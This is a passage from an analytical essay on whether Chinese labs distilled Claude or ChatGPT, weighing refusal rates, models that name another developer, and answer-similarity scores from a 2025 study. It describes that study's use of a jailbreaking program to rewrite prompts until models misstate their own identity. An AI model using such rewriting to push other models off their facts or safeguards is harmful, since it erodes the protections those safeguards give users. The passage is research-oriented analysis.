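For the same reason, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of distilled data. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its six public student models, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million are about 16 times those 800,000. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges were kept after filtering, or how much other training followed.

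Developers choose whether to add safety training separately from whether to distill, and a basic version takes little data. Thirteen examples were enough to make LIMA respond safely to most sensitive test prompts, although it did less well on the malicious ones. A developer that releases a capable model with weak refusals has probably given safety training a low priority, whether or not it also copied Claude. Controlled experiments show that a teacher with weakened refusal can make its students more compliant, but Anthropic's complaint is about distillation from Claude, which refuses harmful requests.

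Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, so the accused companies' next models could provide an informal test. If they refuse no more often than the current models, Claude's answers were probably not what kept refusal rates low. A higher refusal rate would be harder to interpret, because the companies might have added safety training in the meantime.

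### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Outsiders without access to the account records can still question the models. A model from one company sometimes says another company made it, and many people take this as a sign of distillation. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested for this systematically. They started with 50 questions about a model's developer, location and technology, then used a jailbreaking program to rewrite the prompts until the model contradicted the facts about itself. Their "strict" score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model.

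DeepSeek-V3 scored 25% and R1 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced almost no such answers. But some of the prompts may have suggested the false identity. When the researchers counted only answers that named an identity after a prompt that mentioned none, the scores fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1.

Comparing base models with the assistants built from them casts more doubt on the method:

| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, assistant |
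|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The highest score belongs to a base model from Meta, which the US agencies do not accuse. Lee and colleagues interpret the high scores of base models as a sign of more distillation, but they also acknowledge a simpler cause. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers online. A base model trained on them learns that the assistant in a conversation is often called ChatGPT, even if its developer never sent a prompt to OpenAI. DeepSeek has acknowledged that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on many such pages. Assistant training then teaches the model its proper name, which would explain why the Qwen scores fell almost to zero.

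The error can also be absent in a model known to be distilled. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on text from GPT models, yet the model usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft curated the data about Phi-4's identity.

Write $D$ for deliberate distillation from a particular teacher and $I$ for a student that gives that teacher's name as its own. By Bayes' rule,

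$$\frac{P(D \mid I)}{P(\text{not } D \mid I)} = \frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(I \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is good evidence of distillation only if distilled models are much more likely to do this than other models. Phi-4 shows that a developer can make a distilled model unlikely to use the name by cleaning its training data. Web text can also make a model likely to use the name without distillation.

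A model's claim to be Claude may be somewhat better evidence of distillation than a claim to be ChatGPT, at least for older models, because ChatGPT's answers spread across the web earlier and more widely. Of the cases in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 claimed to be another model, 32% involved Claude, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Qwen-Max also tended to decline the role-play first and then introduce itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had absorbed part of Claude's safety training. They didn't measure how often it refused harmful requests, but if they are right, the student inherited a safeguard as well as the name.

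A newer allegation complicates any test run through a company's own service. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs forwarded customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own. If so, an answer in which the model called itself Claude, or a refusal in a safety test, might have come from Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by running downloaded weights.

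### How closely the answers match

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar different models' answers were to GPT-4o's, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). They compared this rating with a count of shared word pairs.

| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3.63 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
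| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max-0919 | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 | 0.269 |

DeepSeek-V3 looks nearly as close to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o does when measured by the rating, but barely closer than Llama when measured by word pairs. Some of the prompts came from ShareGPT, so a developer could have trained on ChatGPT's original answers to them without contacting OpenAI. The 2023 imitation models had already shown that student models readily pick up ChatGPT's layout from that kind of data.

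To validate the rating, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its similarity rose with each pass, but they trained it on the same data they used for the evaluation. DeepSeek's students are a harder test because their teacher, R1, is known. On maths problems, the six students scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to R1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Lee and colleagues treat as one of the less distilled models, scored 3.73 for similarity to GPT-4o on problems from the same collection. R1 itself scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, as high as OpenAI's o1-mini. The students' low style ratings suggest that differences in format lowered their scores, but the measure can't identify a teacher if it rates R1 as more similar to o1-preview than R1's students are to R1.
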